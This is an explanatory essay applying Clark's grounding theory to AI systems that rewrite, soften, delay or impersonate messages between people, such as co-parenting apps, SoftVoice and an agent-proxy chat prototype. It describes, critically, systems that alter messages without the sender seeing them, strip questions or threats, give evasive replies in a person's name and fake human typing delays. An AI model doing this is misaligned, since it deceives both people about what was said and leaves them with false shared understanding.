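# Grounding theory and AI systems that rewrite messages between people: does real-time rewriting weaken common ground while feeling like understanding?

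## What is common ground, and how do two people build it?

Grounding theory, which comes from psychology and linguistics, describes how people in conversation come to share a meaning. Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University, developed it with several colleagues from the early 1980s onward. They drew on philosophers' analyses of shared knowledge and on sociologists' close study of recorded talk. Their central claim is that speaker and listener have to establish shared meaning together. However well the speaker chooses words, the listener also has to give some sign of having understood, and the speaker has to notice the sign and find it good enough.

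In grounding theory, common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and that each takes the other to share. They add to it through grounding, in which they work together to try to establish that the listener has understood what the speaker said well enough for their purpose.

### Why "we both know it" is not enough

The word "mutually" matters in that definition because two people can know the same thing without knowing that the other knows it. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred to say that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know about her visit, but it is not common ground between them. If she had sent one email to both, it would be, because each could also see that the other knew.

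The difference can cause misunderstandings, as Clark and Marshall showed in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981). In their example, Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the newspaper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races* tonight. Later Bob, alone, sees in the late edition that the film is really *Monkey Business*, and he circles the correction in red. Ann picks up the same copy and sees his circle, so she knows that Bob knows, but Bob doesn't know that she has seen it. Then she asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. Both know that it is *Monkey Business*, but Bob thinks that Ann still believes the early edition, so he will probably take her to mean *A Day at the Races*.

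Adding another layer of knowledge does not help. In the next version, Ann finds the correction and marks it, then watches, unseen, as Bob discovers her mark. Now Ann knows that Bob knows that she knows. But Bob doesn't know she saw him, so he may think that Ann believes he is still relying on the early edition and expects him to take her question to be about *A Day at the Races*. Clark and Marshall could construct a similar counterexample for any finite number of layers. They therefore defined mutual knowledge as an endless series: each person knows the fact, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. Replacing "knows" with "believes" gives mutual belief. This suits conversation better because two people's common ground can include a falsehood, such as that Napoleon was Greek, which neither can know.

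Nobody could check an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs. In his 2025 entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Clark counts 30 separate propositions in just the first four steps for two people, and over 11,000 for a group of ten. People choose their words in seconds. Clark's answer, which he takes from the philosopher David Lewis, is that people rely on a shared basis. Say Ken and Maggy agree one morning in London to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each knows that they made the agreement, the agreement makes it plain to each that the other knows this too, and it indicates to both that they are to meet at the museum at noon. That is enough without either of them working through what "she believes that he believes", though the agreement would support as many of those steps as they cared to try.

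Common ground needs a basis that both people share. In *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, Clark (1996) imagines a father and son who each think they mutually believe that the father will be home at six. The father thinks so because of a note he left, which the son never read. The son thinks so because of his own note, which the father never got. Their beliefs match and happen to be true, but Clark concludes that neither is justified, because they aren't based on anything that both of them witnessed.

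### From an utterance to a contribution

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, thought that saying a sentence was not enough to add its content to common ground, which is what two people already share. Many theorists of discourse had assumed it was enough, at least unless someone objected. Suppose a speaker says "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Her listener may be distracted and hear nothing, mishear it as "She's sleeping", think she means Diane, or think Connie is leaving her husband. In each case, the two people end up with different ideas of what they share, and whatever they say next builds on that misunderstanding.

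Clark and Schaefer proposed that conversation is made up of contributions, each of which takes two people to complete. One person offers an utterance in the presentation phase, and the other gives evidence of having understood it in the acceptance phase. The two are trying to reach what Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion, the mutual belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes.

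Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, illustrate grounding with a short exchange from the London-Lund corpus, a large collection of British conversations, many of them casual talk that researchers recorded in secret. A man they call Alan asks a woman, Barbara, "do you and your husband have a j- car". She pauses and says "have a car?" He says "yeah", and she says "no".

Alan's question is the presentation. It is not a clean sentence: he starts a word with "j", drops it and says "car" instead, and Barbara has to work out that the "j" is no part of what he is asking. Once he has finished, she has to judge how well she has followed. Clark and Schaefer distinguish four states that a listener may believe herself to be in:

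- State 0: she did not notice that he said anything.
- State 1: she noticed that he spoke but did not hear the words correctly.
- State 2: she heard the words correctly but did not grasp what he meant.
- State 3: she understood what he meant.

A listener can be in different states for different parts of one utterance. Barbara apparently thinks she is in state 3 for "do you and your husband" and in state 2 for the rest. She can repeat "have a car", so she heard it, but something about it puzzles her. A listener in state 1 would more likely have said "pardon?", as a man does elsewhere in the corpus when he doesn't catch a question.

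Barbara's "have a car?" opens the acceptance phase. It is also a small contribution of its own, a question that Alan answers with "yeah". Barbara then says "no", and by starting to answer his original question she gives him evidence that she now understands it. Alan still has to accept her reply as an answer. If it had made no sense as one, he would have known that she had misunderstood, and they would have kept working on the question. They can therefore say only in retrospect that the asking was over when the "no" began.

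On this analysis, Alan had uttered his question after one turn but had not yet managed to ask it. The four states are the listener's own estimates, so a listener who wrongly believes she is in state 3 will not say "have a car?". She will just answer, and Alan will have to judge from her answer alone whether she understood.

### Why people want signs of success

Barbara's "no" is positive evidence, a sign that the listener has understood. The most obvious form is the acknowledgment, such as "uh huh", "yeah", a nod, or a brief reaction like "gosh". A listener who murmurs "yeah" during a long story passes up a chance to ask for clarification, which implies that she doesn't need any.

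A relevant next turn gives the speaker more evidence of understanding than a "yeah" does. When someone in the corpus asks how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry and hears that it is about a hundred miles, the reply shows that the partner didn't want the words repeated, recognized them as a question, and took the question to be about distance. A reply can also expose a mistake that a "yeah" would have hidden. Another speaker asks who evaluates a property and is told that the building society's surveyor does. "No," the speaker replies, "I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market".

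Clark and Brennan regard continued attention as the most basic kind of positive evidence. Face to face, speakers watch their listeners' eyes and may restart a sentence once the listener looks at them. As long as the listener keeps attending in the expected way, the speaker has some reason to think the listener is following, but a puzzled look takes that reason away. Clark and Schaefer add two stronger signs, paraphrase and word-for-word repetition. They rank repetition highest, which is debatable. The computer scientist David Traum points out in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* that a paraphrase usually shows more understanding, because repeating the words proves only that the listener heard them.

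Clark and Brennan argue that people who treated the absence of complaints as success would save effort but would often accept things they had little reason to accept. Silence is as consistent with state 0 as with state 3, because a listener who never noticed the remark will not query it.

The counts that Clark and Schaefer cite suggest that listeners constantly give speakers more than silence. In turns of thirty words or more, an acknowledgment came after a median of nine words. After an answer to a question, the questioner added a follow-up such as "m" 41% of the time. The share was higher on the telephone (50%) than face to face (36%), where a nod can replace the spoken response. These counts don't show how much speakers need such responses. Better evidence comes from an experiment, described below, in which one student had to tell another how to arrange a set of odd figures. In the first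 round, after the partner had accepted a description, the student giving directions checked again in 35% of cases, with questions like "You've got that one, right?" By the last round the rate had fallen to 5%.

Clark and Schaefer argue that people expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before. Otherwise no conversation could get past its first sentence, because "uh huh" is itself an utterance and would need positive evidence of its own, as would that evidence. In an exchange about a librarian's call number, one speaker reads out "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says "thanks very much". The first speaker accepts the repetition with just a "yes", and the second accepts the "yes" just by moving on. The chain can end there because going on to a relevant next turn, or simply continuing to pay attention, involves no separate utterance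 that would itself need accepting.

Traum doubts that this settles the matter. He argues that evidence that keeps getting weaker must eventually reach zero, and that it is hard to say how "very little evidence needed" differs from "none needed". He also doubts that carrying on always counts as evidence. A bare "no" would be incoherent unless someone had asked a question, so it is a strong sign that the question got through. But if a speaker continues a story after the listener's "uh huh", the next sentence would have fitted just as well had the speaker never heard the "uh huh". This criticism is fair and applies beyond the regress. How much a turn reveals depends on how closely it is tied to the one before, so "sounds good", which could follow almost anything, reveals little.

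### Repair and the cost of getting it right

Repair is any move that fixes trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Alan repairs his own speech within the presentation, before Barbara responds, when he drops the "j" and says "car". Barbara prompts a repair during the acceptance phase when she asks "have a car?" Sometimes the partner also supplies the correction. One speaker in the corpus mentions "a man called Annegra?" with a rising tone and a pause, the listener says "yeah, Allegra", and the speaker uses the right name and continues. The repair in the property example, "no, I meant", came even later because the speaker learned of the trouble only from the answer.

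Sociologists found that people prefer to fix their own utterances and to start the fix without waiting for a prompt. Clark and his colleagues explain both preferences by the principle of least collaborative effort, the idea that people try to minimize the work they both do from the start of a contribution until both accept it. Speakers can repair their own utterances in a word or two, without the extra turns that a prompt from the partner would add.

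People often say things they know to be inadequate, like "what's his name". An older principle of least effort doesn't explain this, because it says speakers should find the shortest expression that will do, as if they were writing for a distant reader. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, give three reasons: speakers are short of time, some descriptions are too complicated to deliver in one piece, and a speaker often cannot tell in advance what the listener will recognize. Offering a rough version and letting the partner help can take less effort overall.

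Their experiment showed the principle in practice. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat with a screen between them. Each student had the same twelve cards, showing abstract figures from the Chinese tangram puzzle, and one student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the cards in a given order. They could talk freely, and each pair did the task six times, with a new order each time. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one.

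Speakers needed fewer words partly because a shorter description is enough when fewer cards remain, and descriptions did get shorter as each round went on. But the drop was 4.6 words per card in round one, 1.0 in round two and 0.4 in round six, whereas the number of remaining cards alone should have produced the same drop in every round. By round six the pair had agreed on names for the figures, and the number of remaining cards hardly mattered. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite earlier work in which speakers shortened their descriptions over time only if their listeners could talk back. Their own study is small and its task unusual, but it supports the idea that the partner's replies, as well as the speaker's practice, make shorter descriptions possible.

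The effort it takes to show understanding depends on the medium. A nod is easy across a table but impossible in a letter. How much understanding is enough depends on the purpose. Someone who needs to drive to a house will insist on understanding the directions, but at a party the same person may let a stranger describe where he lives without trying to follow it. Partners may also disagree about how much is enough. A father may keep testing whether his five-year-old understands the rules of a game long after the boy is sure he does.

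### People can meet the criterion and be wrong

Two people meet the grounding criterion when they mutually believe that the listener has understood, whether or not she has. Neither can directly compare what the speaker meant with what the listener understood. As Clark and Marshall put it, each can only make a one-sided judgment of the form "I know that we both know". Each bases that judgment on what the other says and does.

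That evidence can mislead. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs say that a listener who goes on to the next contribution signals that she believes she has understood, but she may be mistaken or pretending. Rejecting a description takes extra turns, and it suggests that the speaker did a poor job or that the listener is slow. A listener may therefore let a doubtful phrase pass, hoping that it will become clear later or will not matter. In such conversations, they expect speakers to feel well enough understood "even when they are not."

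Honest partners who are trying hard can end up in the same position. The students in the tangram task stopped the clock only when they were satisfied that their cards matched, but the experimenters found an error rate of 2%. Some errors may have been accidentally misplaced cards. Still, the students learned of them because someone outside the conversation could see both sets of cards.

Clark describes a father and son looking at a shell on a beach. The father takes it to be common ground that it is a snail shell, and the son takes it to be common ground that it is a conch. They have no mutual belief about what kind of shell it is, but each believes that they do and will speak and act accordingly. The father finds out only if he later asks what his son thought of the snail shell, and the boy says, "What snail shell?" This differs from the Napoleon example, in which two people do share a belief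 that is false.

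## What can an AI system placed between two people do to their messages?

The father and son on the beach misunderstood each other, but each heard the other's own words. When people talk through software, it can change their words on the way. A phone can translate one caller's Spanish into English before the other hears it, and a parenting app can remove the insults from a text message before the recipient opens it. Both are intermediaries, systems that alter, generate, withhold or re-time messages between two people.

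### A definition and two dimensions

Researchers call the result AI-mediated communication. The usual definition comes from *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020), which describes it as communication between people in which a computational agent acts on behalf of one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve some goal. "AI" here includes any system that takes in information and acts to get the best expected outcome, so autocorrect counts as well as a language model. The system has to operate on messages between people, so talking to Siri doesn't count, because Siri isn't acting on behalf of another person. The definition also excludes software that ranks a news feed or filters email, since it supports communication only indirectly.

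The definition fits some newer products only loosely. A game company that rewords a player's swearing is hardly acting on that player's behalf. Holding a message back until evening doesn't obviously modify, augment or generate it, but it can change how the person waiting for an answer interprets the silence. The word "intermediary" covers these cases too.

Hancock and colleagues list several dimensions along which such systems vary, including the medium, the goal, and whether the system serves the sender or the receiver. The two that matter most for common ground are magnitude and autonomy. Magnitude is how much the system changes a message, from fixing the spelling to writing the whole thing. Autonomy is how far the system can act on messages without the sender's supervision, which ranges from letting the sender pick from a few suggestions to carrying on a conversation with hardly any input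 from the person it represents.

Autonomy affects whether the sender knows what the recipient read. In sender-approved rewriting, the sender reads and accepts the new version before it goes out, whereas in autonomous rewriting it goes out without the sender having seen it. When the sender has approved the text, both people see the same words, though the sender can still misjudge how the recipient will take them, as any writer can.

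Magnitude is harder to judge, because changing a few words can alter the meaning more than a complete rewording does. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of someone who drafts a post saying "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." A button marked "Improve my post" returns a version that begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI" and talks of revolutionizing education for every student. The writer finds it more engaging and publishes it. The new version takes the same side but drops the "might", so readers will think the writer is more certain than the first draft suggested, even though the writer approved every word. LinkedIn offered a feature of this kind for more than two years before discontinuing it.

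### What current products change

Suggested replies combine high magnitude with low autonomy, because the software writes every word but nothing is sent until a person chooses it. Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* describes detailed replies that appear at the bottom of an email thread for the user to select. Gmail's drafting tool, Help me write, gives the user more control. It used to offer only preset revisions such as Polish, Formalize and Shorten. Since July 2026, according to Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026), users can type their own instructions, such as adding a deadline, and undo the result.

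OurFamilyWizard, a messaging service for separated parents, offers rewriting for more heated exchanges. Its *ToneMeter & Writing Assistant* describes one tool that flags language likely to raise tension and another that suggests a calmer version in a tone the parent picks. The parent can accept, edit or ignore the suggestion. The company promises that the assistant "doesn't change your meaning", but gives no test results to support this.

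Live translation changes every word to keep the meaning. It is hard to say how autonomous it is. Apple's *Use Live Translation on iPhone* describes how the translation appears in the Messages app while the sender types. The sender can read it before sending it, but someone who needs a translator usually can't judge whether the translation is right. On a phone call, the caller can't check the translation first, because the other person hears it spoken as the caller talks.

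Tone filters can change how a speaker sounds without changing the words. In February 2026 the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank launched SoftVoice, a system meant to protect call-center staff from abusive customers. It makes angry callers sound calmer to the operator by adjusting features of the voice such as pitch and intensity. SoftBank (2026) reports that in tests the processed voices scored more than 30% lower on an index of perceived anger, with no measurable harm to call quality or handling times. SoftBank says that the meaning of the speech stays intact. The words do stay the same, but an irritated caller and a desperate one may use the same words, and the operator may need to tell them apart. SoftBank's reported tests don't cover this.

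The gaming platform Roblox rewrites text autonomously. Its filters have long replaced forbidden language with a row of # signs. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (March 2026) announced that software would now reword profanity in game chat, so that "Hurry tf up!" might arrive as "Hurry up!" The company gives the example of a player who swears while warning a friend about a monster. Under the old filter, the friend saw only "###########". Rewording probably improves understanding in this case, since the friend now learns about the monster and loses mostly emphasis.

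BestInterest, another app for separated parents, has a feature called Message Shield that rewrites the other parent's messages before the user reads them. In Karen Covy's podcast interview *How The Best Interest CoParenting App Can Give You Peace*, founder Sol Kennedy gives the example of a father who reminds the mother to pick up the children from soccer at 3 p.m. "because you are always late". She sees only that he would like her to pick them up at soccer at 3 p.m. By default the app writes this in the third person, in what Kennedy calls a "mediator voice", so it doesn't present the new sentence as the father's own words.

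### Who sees which version

The products differ a good deal in what they let each person see.

| Product | The sender sees | The recipient sees |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail's Help me write | Own draft and the AI's edits | Only the version the sender sends |
| OurFamilyWizard's Writing Assistant | Own draft and the suggestion | Only the version the sender sends |
| Live Translation in Messages | Original and translation | Original and translation |
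| Chat rephrasing on Roblox | The forbidden wording and, once it is in the chat, the new wording | Only the new wording, with a notice |
| SoftVoice | (Hears) own voice | (Hears) only the softened voice |
| BestInterest's Message Shield | Only the original | The rewrite first, then the original if they open it |

The notice on Roblox goes to everyone in the chat, so the friend knows that the sender typed something else, but not what. Apple's Messages is the most open of these, since a recipient who knows some of the other language can compare the two texts. On translated phone calls, both parties get an alert about the translation. SoftBank's announcement mentions no such notice to the caller, who may not realize that the operator hears a calmer voice.

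BestInterest saves the original message and marks that there is more to read, so the recipient can always find out what the other parent wrote. The sender may not know that the app is involved, because in what the company calls solo mode, one parent installs it and the other keeps sending ordinary texts. In the Mediate This! podcast episode *Sol Kennedy on Using AI to Reduce Co-Parenting Conflict*, Kennedy says that about 60% of users have it set up this way.

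In the same interview, Kennedy describes a parent who demands that the other pick up the children at nine "or else". The app passes on the time and hides the threat, and the recipient might answer "ok". Kennedy thinks this could calm the exchange for both of them, and it may. But the recipient has agreed only to a pickup time, while the sender will read the "ok" as a reply to the whole message, including the threat.

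The app also changes when messages arrive. A user can choose to get notifications only once an hour or once a day, though the software immediately lets through anything it classes as urgent. Covy asked whether the wait would make an angry sender angrier. Kennedy said it could, but that the sender would get used to slower answers over time. He advises telling the sender about the limit only if they are likely to take it reasonably. The delay may well be worth it for someone whose former partner sends abuse all day, but the sender can't tell from a late reply whether the recipient was busy, was ignoring the message or had not yet been notified of it.

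### A design in which no message passes directly

All these products start from a message that one person wrote or spoke to the other. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a text chat in which the two people never exchange messages directly. Alice chats with an AI agent that stands in for Bob, while Bob chats separately with an agent that stands in for Alice. The agents pass information to each other behind the scenes. The design ranks high in both magnitude and autonomy, and Aoyama and colleagues found little earlier research on that combination.

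They illustrate it with a trip to the cinema. Alice writes, "Yesterday I went to a cinema." The agent playing Bob records this as "Alice told Bob that she went to a cinema on Sep. 12" and sends the record to the agent playing Alice, which stores it. Later, when it judges the moment suitable, that agent writes to Bob, "Oh, I went to a movie theater yesterday!"

The fact is preserved, and few people would mind the change of wording. But the record has "told Bob" when Bob has heard nothing, and he will hear about it only if his agent finds a chance to mention it. "Yesterday" also had to be converted to a date and then back to "yesterday", which is true only if Bob's agent brings up the cinema on the same day Alice did.

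#### Changing the meaning on purpose

A designer can adjust both what the agents extract and how they talk. For a lively conversation, Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the agents pass on the content of each remark without its emotional intensity, then deliver everything with high enthusiasm and overreact to whatever the person says. They also describe, but did not build, a system for calm discussion between two people who have different political views and tend to get into emotional arguments. The agents extract only each person's core arguments, leaving out emotional outbursts and attitudes, and present them in an empathetic and understanding way. So Bob would receive Alice's argument without her anger, and could easily credit her with empathy that came from the software.

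Aoyama and colleagues use the term "modulation" for differences between the meaning sent and the meaning received that a designer introduces for a purpose, whereas older models of communication treat any difference between the two as an error. They distinguish two forms. In the first, the system changes the words to convey the meaning, as a translator does. In the second, it changes the meaning to suit the goal of the conversation. They list mediating political debates under the second form.

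They also say that the model works by "facilitating shared understanding between the human participants". For translation, the two aims are compatible. For the calm discussion, they are compatible only if Alice's anger wasn't part of what she wanted Bob to understand. Sometimes it isn't, and people often regret what they say when they're angry. But if Alice is angry because a policy would make her lose her job, Bob learns from her anger how much is at stake for her, which he may not learn from a summary of her core argument.

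#### The prototype

The system they built has the gentler purpose of helping two strangers have a good first conversation in Japanese. It uses GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, to extract information and write the replies. The extraction prompt is just an instruction to describe the latest message, and the sample answer includes the emotion, a man's excitement about a trip to Tokyo.

The reply prompt instructs the model to write as if it were the absent person and to make the partner feel that "this person could be a friend of mine". It lists information from the other chat for the model to work into the conversation. It also forbids opening with agreement or empathy, because in a pilot study GPT-4o tended to produce generic sympathy that could seem insincere.

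The prompt instructs the model to "give an evasive response" when the partner asks a question it lacks the information to answer. If Bob asks which film Alice saw and she never mentioned the title, the agent has to dodge the question while speaking as Alice. His question may still reach her, because the system also extracts information from his chat, but he has no way of knowing that. He might reasonably conclude that she would rather not say.

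With another prompt, the model checks whether the agent has passed on a piece of information. It receives the conversation log and answers "true" or "false". "True" means that the cinema has come up in Bob's chat, whether or not Bob took it in.

GPT-4o writes a reply almost at once, so the system delays it to seem more human. It splits the reply into sentences and waits 2.5 seconds per Japanese character before sending each one, or 25 seconds for a ten-character sentence. Aoyama and colleagues chose this rate in the pilot study to make the chat feel less unnatural. If a new message arrives during the wait, from the person or the other agent, the system discards the unsent sentences and writes a new reply. Bob may think the pause is Alice thinking or typing, but its length depends only on the number of characters.

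#### A fast loop and a slow one

Feedback in this design runs in two loops. The inner loop connects each person with their own agent. If Alice says, "I went hiking yesterday," her agent might answer, "That sounds refreshing!" without waiting for Bob, who may be asleep. The outer loop connects Alice and Bob through both agents and carries the substance of what they tell each other. It is slower because each agent extracts information from its own chat, and the other agent waits for a good moment to bring it up.

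Aoyama and colleagues see the inner loop as a benefit because it can make a slow exchange feel live. They contrast it with communication scholar Wilbur Schramm's older model, in which a listener's reaction lets the speaker notice problems and adjust the message. Alice's agent replies before Bob has read anything, so she can't learn from its reply whether he understood.

They suggest going further, with chats in which person A believes she is talking to B, B believes he is talking to C, and C believes he is talking to A. They also say that users should have some control over how the system changes their messages, and they call for controlled experiments that compare the model with ordinary chat on understanding, rapport and task performance, while varying how much the agents change and how independently they act. Their paper describes a prototype and the pilot work used to tune it, but reports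 no controlled user study, so it offers no evidence yet that people who chat this way come to understand each other.

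## What does grounding theory predict when messages are rewritten on the way?

Clark and his colleagues wrote about people who hear or read each other's own words. They never said what should happen when software changes those words before they arrive, so any prediction has to be derived from their theory.

In grounding theory, a speaker judges from her listener's reply whether he has understood her. The reply is evidence because it responds to what she said. If a system has changed her message without telling her, he is responding to something else, but she will still read his reply as a response to her own words. If the system also smooths his reply, she may see no sign of trouble, however badly he has misunderstood. The theory therefore predicts that hidden rewriting can lead two people to believe they share a meaning when they don't. It doesn't predict this in every case, because several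 ordinary conditions can prevent it.

### One reluctant offer, delivered four ways

Ann and Ben are arranging a dinner. Ann types "I suppose I could host" (*u*), meaning that she would rather not but will if nobody else can (*p*). The system delivers *u′* to Ben, who takes her to mean *q*. He types the reply *r*, which the system delivers as *r′*. They have understood each other if *q* is close enough to *p* for arranging the dinner. Ann can't see *u′*, *q* or *r*, so she has to judge whether they have from what she meant, what she typed and the reply that reached her.

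If the system alters nothing, Ben reads "I suppose I could host", and he will probably notice the reluctance and ask whether Ann is sure. If he misses it and writes "Great, your place then", Ann may wonder whether he caught her tone, and she can add "only if nobody else wants to". People still misunderstand each other this way, but Ben is responding to Ann's own words, and she reads his response as he wrote it.

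If the system alters only the presentation, Ben receives "I'd love to host!" and replies "Great, your place then." He has reached state 3, full understanding, for the message he received. Ann thinks he has accepted her reluctant offer, and may be a little hurt that he didn't try to talk her out of it. Clark and Brennan define both phases of a contribution in terms of the same utterance, *u*. Ann presents *u* on the assumption that, if Ben gives good enough evidence, she can believe he understands what she means by it. Ben accepts *u* by giving evidence that he does. After the rewrite, Ben's evidence is about *u′*, but Ann applies it to *u*.

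Whether she finds out depends on how much his reply reveals about what he read. "Great, your place then" fits a reluctant offer as well as an eager one, but "I'm so glad you're keen" would make her wonder why he thought so.

Even if Ann notices something odd, her correction goes through the same system. She might type "I'm not that keen, to be honest", and Ben might read "Happy to be flexible!" *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) makes the general point that a repair takes the same route as the original message and can go wrong in the same ways.

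The system might instead alter only the acceptance. Ben reads Ann's own words, can't tell what she means, and types "Do you actually want to, or are you just being nice?" The system changes this to "That would be lovely, thank you!", so Ann thinks he has accepted her offer. When she writes that seven o'clock would suit her, Ben may conclude that she does want to host. The misunderstanding began with ordinary vagueness. Ben was right to ask about it, but the system removed his question before Ann could answer.

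Names and numbers are vulnerable in the same way, because people check them by repeating them. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. In another call, a man gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place, the other speaker repeats it as "forty-one", and he corrects it at once. If a system had condensed the repetition to "Got it, thanks", both speakers would have been sure of the address, but one would have had it wrong.

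The theory predicts the most trouble when the system alters both people's messages. Ben receives "I'd love to host!" from Ann and is surprised, because he knows she dislikes having people over. He types "Really? I thought you hated hosting." That would have alerted her to the misunderstanding, but the system changes it to "Lovely, thank you!" She doesn't answer his question because she never saw it, and he lets it drop. Although neither has been careless, Ann now thinks Ben knows she is doing everyone a favour, while he thinks she is looking forward to it.

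Changing the words doesn't always cause a misunderstanding. If the system had delivered "I could host if nobody else wants to", Ben would have understood what Ann meant, perhaps better than from her own sentence. The harm comes from a difference between *p* and *q*, which a difference between *u* and *u′* may or may not cause.

### When two people take different things for granted

Ann and Ben are now in what the philosopher Robert Stalnaker calls a defective context. His 2002 article *Common ground* defines presupposing something as taking it for granted as part of the common ground. A context is defective when the people in a conversation presuppose different things, and Stalnaker points out that this can happen without anyone noticing.

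He also shows that whenever two people's presuppositions differ, at least one of them has a false belief. Here both do, because Ann believes they both know she is reluctant, and Ben believes they both know she is keen. Neither her reluctance nor her keenness is common ground. This is false common ground, in which two people believe they share a meaning but each holds a different one. The term is narrower than "defective context", which also covers conversations in which one person has noticed the mismatch and kept quiet.

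Hidden rewriting also removes the shared knowledge of what was said, which conversation normally provides. Stalnaker describes two Californians sitting together in the evening when the lights go out. Each notices, and each knows that the other has noticed, so the power cut immediately becomes common belief. An utterance usually becomes common belief in the same way, because however Ben interprets Ann's words, both of them know that she said them. After a hidden rewrite they don't. If Ann later complains that she only said she *supposed* she could host, Ben will answer that she said nothing of the kind, and each will have a chat log that supports their account. They lose this shared knowledge even when the rewrite preserves the meaning, though in that case the loss will seldom matter.

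Such a mismatch might correct itself. Stalnaker argued in a 1978 paper that defective contexts tend to do so, because people want to communicate and give so many clues about what they are taking for granted that they can usually tell when they have diverged. Peet's *Defective Contexts* quotes this argument and disputes it. Peet considers it plausible, without trying to prove it, that people attach slightly different ideas to the same words and that the resulting mismatches are often too small for anyone to notice. Peet adds that people leave some mismatches alone on purpose. For example, someone who doubts a friend's story about climbing El Capitan may let it pass to avoid a quarrel.

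Some evidence comes from human conversations with no AI between the speakers. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, studied recordings in which one person describes a route to a partner whose map differs slightly, and neither can see the other's map. They used GPT-5 to label what the speaker meant and what the listener understood for about 13,000 references to landmarks. Full misunderstandings were rare, but mismatches arose systematically where the speaker's map had two copies of a landmark, such as a parked van, and the listener's map had only one, so the listener had no reason to ask which one the speaker meant.

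The rarity of full misunderstandings favours Stalnaker, at least when people are discussing landmarks on a map and can ask a question at any moment. It is weaker evidence about the shades of meaning that concern Peet, and the exact rates should be treated with some caution because a language model did the labelling. Stalnaker expects misunderstandings to be corrected because people give clues to them, and surprise, hesitation and irritation are among the best clues. A tone filter removes these, so even if he is right about ordinary talk, an intermediary can take away his reason for optimism.

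### What becomes cheaper and what becomes dearer

Clark and Brennan compare media by eight properties that affect grounding, such as whether people can see each other. Three of these properties are relevant to rewriting. A medium is revisable if the sender can change a message privately before sending it, and reviewable if the recipient can go back to it later. It is sequential if turns stay in order, with no unrelated messages between a remark and its reply. Email and letters are revisable and reviewable but not sequential.

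Rewriting software adds revisability when the sender approves the result. With autonomous rewriting, the software edits the message without her approval, so she can't know that what arrives is what she settled on. Reviewability may then do harm, because if Ann starts to have doubts, she can scroll up, see her own "I suppose I could host" followed by Ben's "Great", and feel reassured, even though Ben may have read something different. A system that holds messages back or runs separate chats also disturbs the sequence, since Ann will tend to read an "ok" as the answer to whatever message is just above it.

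The same chapter lists eleven costs of grounding. Rewriting reduces formulation costs, the effort of working out how to phrase something. For people who need a translator, it also reduces the cost of understanding. It can also prevent some faults, which are mistakes in what a person says, including those that make the speaker look rude or illiterate. These are good reasons to use such tools.

Rewriting makes repair harder. Speakers usually fix their own mistakes as soon as they detect them, but Ann can't detect a mistake in a sentence she has never seen. Only Ben can catch it, and he has no reason to question "I'd love to host!", which is clear, fluent and friendly. Clark and Brennan say that repairs that depend on the other person take a lot of effort in media like email, so writers do better to get the message right before they send it. Ann can't do that when the system rewrites her message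 autonomously. Mistakes also tend to lead to further mistakes. Ben tells the others how keen Ann was, and somebody suggests that she host every month.

The effort of grounding also produces evidence of understanding. In one exchange that Clark and Brennan quote, a speaker gets stuck at "That tree has, uh, uh", the listener supplies "tentworms", and the speaker says "yeah". The speaker gets the missing word and learns that the listener is following. If predictive text had supplied the word, the speaker would have learned nothing about the listener. Since people try to minimize the work of grounding, the theory gives some reason to think that they would accept the easier option and lose a check on understanding without deciding to.

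The Intersubjective Model is the most extreme case of this, because the agent speaking as Bob can acknowledge Alice's remark while Bob is still in state 0, unaware that she has said anything. Aoyama and colleagues expect the slower exchange between the agents to preserve the larger intent of the conversation. Grounding theory gives a reason to doubt this, because quick replies are one of the main ways people find out whether that intent has been understood.

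### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the replies. Ben understands 80% of Ann's messages. His reply looks reassuring 95% of the time when he has understood, and still does 30% of the time when he has misunderstood, because some replies would fit either way. If Ann gets a reassuring reply, how sure should she be that he understood?

Out of 100 messages, Ben understands 80 and sends a reassuring reply to 76 of those. He misunderstands 20 and sends a reassuring reply to 6. So 76 of the 82 reassuring replies come from real understanding, or about 93%. Written as Bayes' rule, the calculation is:

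(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.76 / 0.82 ≈ 0.93

Now a system starts rewriting messages in both directions. It distorts Ann's messages, so that Ben understands only 60% of them, and it softens his replies, so that 90% of his misunderstandings look reassuring to her. The chance that Ben has understood her when his reply looks reassuring falls to 61%. If Ann doesn't know about the system, she will reason as before and still be 93% sure that he has understood. The table also shows what happens if the system alters only one side.

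| What the system alters | Messages Ben understands, out of 100 | Reassuring replies Ann sees | Reassuring replies that hide a misunderstanding | Chance that he understood, given a reassuring reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 82 | 6 | 93% |
| Only Ann's messages | 60 | 69 | 12 | 83% |
| Only Ben's replies | 80 | 94 | 18 | 81% |
| Both | 60 | 93 | 36 | 61% |

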